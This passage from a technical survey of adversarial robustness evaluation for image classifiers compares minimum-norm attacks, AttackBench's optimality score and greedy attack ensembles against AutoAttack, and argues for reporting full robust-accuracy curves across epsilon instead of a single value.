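| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0 to 0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

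On 5,000 ImageNet images, 0.06 percentage points is three images. Calculating distances for all 1,000 classes gave the same robust accuracy as calculating them for 100, so considering more target classes would probably add little. Replacing APGD with targeted FAB weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy at 60.64% instead of 59.84% on the transformer that leads the ImageNet list.

For an image that no attack breaks, MALT takes 1,900 passes through the network and AutoAttack takes 9,727, counting forward and backward passes equally. Most of this saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack. AutoAttack's targeted APGD takes 1,800 passes, and MALT's method of choosing targets adds 100. MALT is therefore a good replacement on ordinary adversarially trained networks with many classes. On a network with misleading gradients, a tester would still need Square Attack.

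### Minimum-norm attacks that finish in one run

Carlini and Wagner's attack repeats a long optimisation for each value of its constant c. Several later attacks adjust the size of the perturbation during a single run.

- Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, works in L_2. After each gradient step, it rescales the perturbation to a current radius. It then makes the radius slightly smaller if the image is misclassified and slightly larger if not.
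- Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues in 2021, extends this idea to L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear formula. The changes in radius shrink over time, so the search settles close to the boundary.
- ALMA, published by Rony and colleagues in 2021, keeps a penalty on the label, as Carlini and Wagner did, but updates its weight as it goes. The weight rises while the label is still correct and falls after the attack succeeds.
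- PDPGD, published by Matyasko and Chau in 2021, also updates this weight during the run, but handles the norm in a separate step. In L_1, that step subtracts a small amount from the size of every change and sets the smallest changes to zero.

These attacks usually take about 1,000 steps at most, compared with up to 200,000 for Carlini and Wagner's original settings.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

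Papers that introduce attacks usually choose their own networks, budgets and versions of the competing code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They limited each attack to 2,000 passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded, so that these attacks also returned a distance.

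They plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measured the area A under the curve. A stronger attack gives a smaller area. They also built a reference curve by keeping the smallest distance that any attack had found for each image. Let A* be the area under this curve, ε_0 the radius at which it reaches zero, and ρ_0 the clean accuracy. The attack's optimality is

(ρ_0·ε_0 − A) / (ρ_0·ε_0 − A*)

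An attack scores 100% if it finds the smallest known distance for every image. For example, if the smallest known distances for two test images are 0.02 and 0.10, an attack might find 0.04 and 0.10. The areas equal the average distances, which are 0.06 for the smallest known distances and 0.07 for the attack. Subtracting each area from 0.10 gives 0.04 and 0.03, so the attack scores 0.03/0.04 = 75%.

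Adding a third image for which every attack finds a distance of 1 raises the score to 98.9%, although the attack still needs twice the necessary distance on the first image. The hardest image sets ε_0, and when ε_0 is much larger than the typical distance, all scores are close to 100%. Attacks with similar high scores can therefore differ more on individual images.

The table gives the two best attacks in each norm on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five networks.

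| Norm | Best | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L_1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | L_1-APGD, 90.9% |
| L_2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L_∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

APGD does well at finding minimum distances, although it was not designed to do so. But it can be slow. On ImageNet in L_1, it scored 98.0% in about 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in 339 seconds. Nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's case for adjusting the step size during a run.

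The implementation of an attack can matter more than the choice of attack. In L_1 on CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD scored about 26% because it ran five restarts at each radius by default and used up its budget before trying smaller radii. On ImageNet in L_∞, Croce and Hein's original APGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the other version used the DLR loss, which may explain the difference. Cinà and colleagues also found errors that made some attacks crash.

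### Building an ensemble for a fixed number of queries

AttackBench ranks attacks one by one, but the best single attacks may not form the best combination. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) look for combinations that come close to what they call the attack frontier. This is the robust accuracy curve obtained by running every attack in a pool to its limit and keeping the smallest distance found for each image.

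Their pool contains the four attacks described above, along with σ-zero, a variant of PDPGD for L_2, and APGD_min, their own minimum-norm version of APGD. APGD_min estimates its first radius with the linear distance formula, then adjusts the radius during the run as FMN does. Its step size changes in proportion to the radius. At each of APGD's checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far. In L_1, it also keeps the exact projection and sparse steps of L_1-APGD.

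Each attack in the pool can have a basic run, up to five random restarts and, for nine wrong classes, targeted runs. A run takes up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. Scionis and colleagues divide a total budget among these runs with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider raising the budget of each run to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
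3. Calculate how much each increase would improve the average optimality on the training networks, and divide by the number of added queries.
4. Make the increase with the best ratio, and repeat until the total budget is used up or nothing improves the result.

An earlier method, AutoAE, also divided iterations greedily, but for a single ε. Scionis and colleagues saved the allocation at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue from there later. More queries can only lower the measured curve. If a new defence looks worse than an established one after 4,000 queries, the tester can stop, provided the established defence's curve is accurate.

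In L_∞, the procedure divides 12,000 queries into 7,500 for APGD_min, 3,500 for PDPGD and 1,000 for FMN. In L_2, it gives about half to the variant of PDPGD and a quarter to ALMA. It gives none to DDN, which ranked first in L_2 in AttackBench. The procedure allocates queries to an attack only for what it adds to the others, so a strong attack can receive none if it is redundant.

### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

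Scionis and colleagues used 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks. They built the ensembles on 17 of the 30 and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. Average optimality on the 13 stayed within 0.4 points of its value on the 17. This is a fairly mild test of generalisation, because several of the 13 come from the same research groups as networks among the 17 and use closely related methods.

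The table compares AutoAttack with the ensembles at 12,000 queries on the held-out networks. The third column gives the number of networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack by optimality, and the fourth gives the number by robust accuracy at the usual ε. For L_1, the usual ε is 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet.

| Norm | Average optimality, AutoAttack and ensemble | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual ε | Average change in robust accuracy at the usual ε |
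|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 97.8% and 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L_2 | 97.1% and 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L_∞ | 99.2% and 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The L_2 result is the strongest, and with 4,000 queries the ensemble already did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 networks. The largest drop at the usual ε was from 20.3% to 15.5%, on an ImageNet network, but that network, like all the ImageNet networks in the study, was trained for L_∞ robustness. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only for L_2 robustness, which were among the 17 used to build the ensembles, the ensemble and AutoAttack differed by at most one image in 1,000. AutoAttack's weakness in L_2 therefore appears mainly on networks trained for another norm, and the RobustBench ranking in L_2 probably changes little.

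In L_∞, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the radius where people usually use it. The ensemble beat it on one network and tied it on four. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32.2% and the ensemble only to 33.1%, so AutoAttack broke at least nine images that the ensemble missed.

The comparison over the whole curve also depends on how Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve. AutoAttack does not return a minimum distance, so they ran it at ten values of ε and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below these lines, the estimate makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The error may be small, but the differences in L_∞ are also small, with six of the ten wins by less than 0.4 points of optimality.

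An optimality of 99.6% is also relative to the pool of attacks, so the measured curve may be more than 0.4% away from the true one. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, the frontier misses them too. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reliably test defences with misleading gradients. Against k-winners-take-all, one such defence, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks had missed. Of the methods discussed here, only exact solvers and certificates can bound the distance to the true worst case.

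Which method takes less computation depends on the network and on whether the tester wants results for one ε or for a whole curve. AutoAttack stops as soon as it succeeds on an image. In L_∞ it used on average between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, depending on the held-out network, while the largest ensemble always has a budget of 12,000. AutoAttack therefore usually needs fewer queries than this ensemble for a single ε, but a tester would have to run it ten times for a curve with ten radii.

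### Whether to rank defences at a single ε

Scionis and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should not depend on one value of ε. When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten L_2 radii, 17 networks moved by at least five places. In L_∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

The accuracy curves of two CIFAR-10 networks cross as the L_2 radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, a network trained against L_∞ attacks keeps 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against L_1, L_2 and L_∞ attacks keeps 58.9%. At larger radii, the second network is more accurate. The first is therefore the better choice for a user who expects small perturbations, though the second may be preferable if they expect large ones.

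Some of these changes in ranking matter less in practice. At very small radii, the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. At very large radii, few images are still classified correctly, so a handful of them can change the order. The L_2 ranking also includes many networks trained for other norms, which would not normally be compared in that category.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to replace the single ε. They divide the area under a network's curve by the area under a "defense frontier", which uses the largest distance that any network in the study achieved for each image. The area under a network's curve is the average distance at which the ensemble breaks an image, counting images that the network already gets wrong as zero. Dividing by the frontier's area rescales the scores without changing their order, so the index ranks networks by this average distance.

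By this measure, the best CIFAR-10 network in L_∞ is one from Gowal's group, which scores 87.7%, ahead of two networks that score 83.8% and 83.7%. Those two were slightly more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 67.8% each compared with 66.5% for the Gowal network. The Gowal network ranks only 16th of 20 by its L_2 score.

Averaging the adversarial distances found for each image avoids choosing one ε, but it gives weight to every radius up to the largest distance. Some of these radii are large enough to change what a person sees in the image, and a few images with very large distances can raise a network's average. A leaderboard with a fixed ε doesn't measure robustness beyond that radius, which is reasonable if the radius marks the limit of harmless changes. The usual values are conventions that mark this limit only roughly, so publishing the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε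 alongside the result at the usual ε would let readers judge robustness at that radius and at others.
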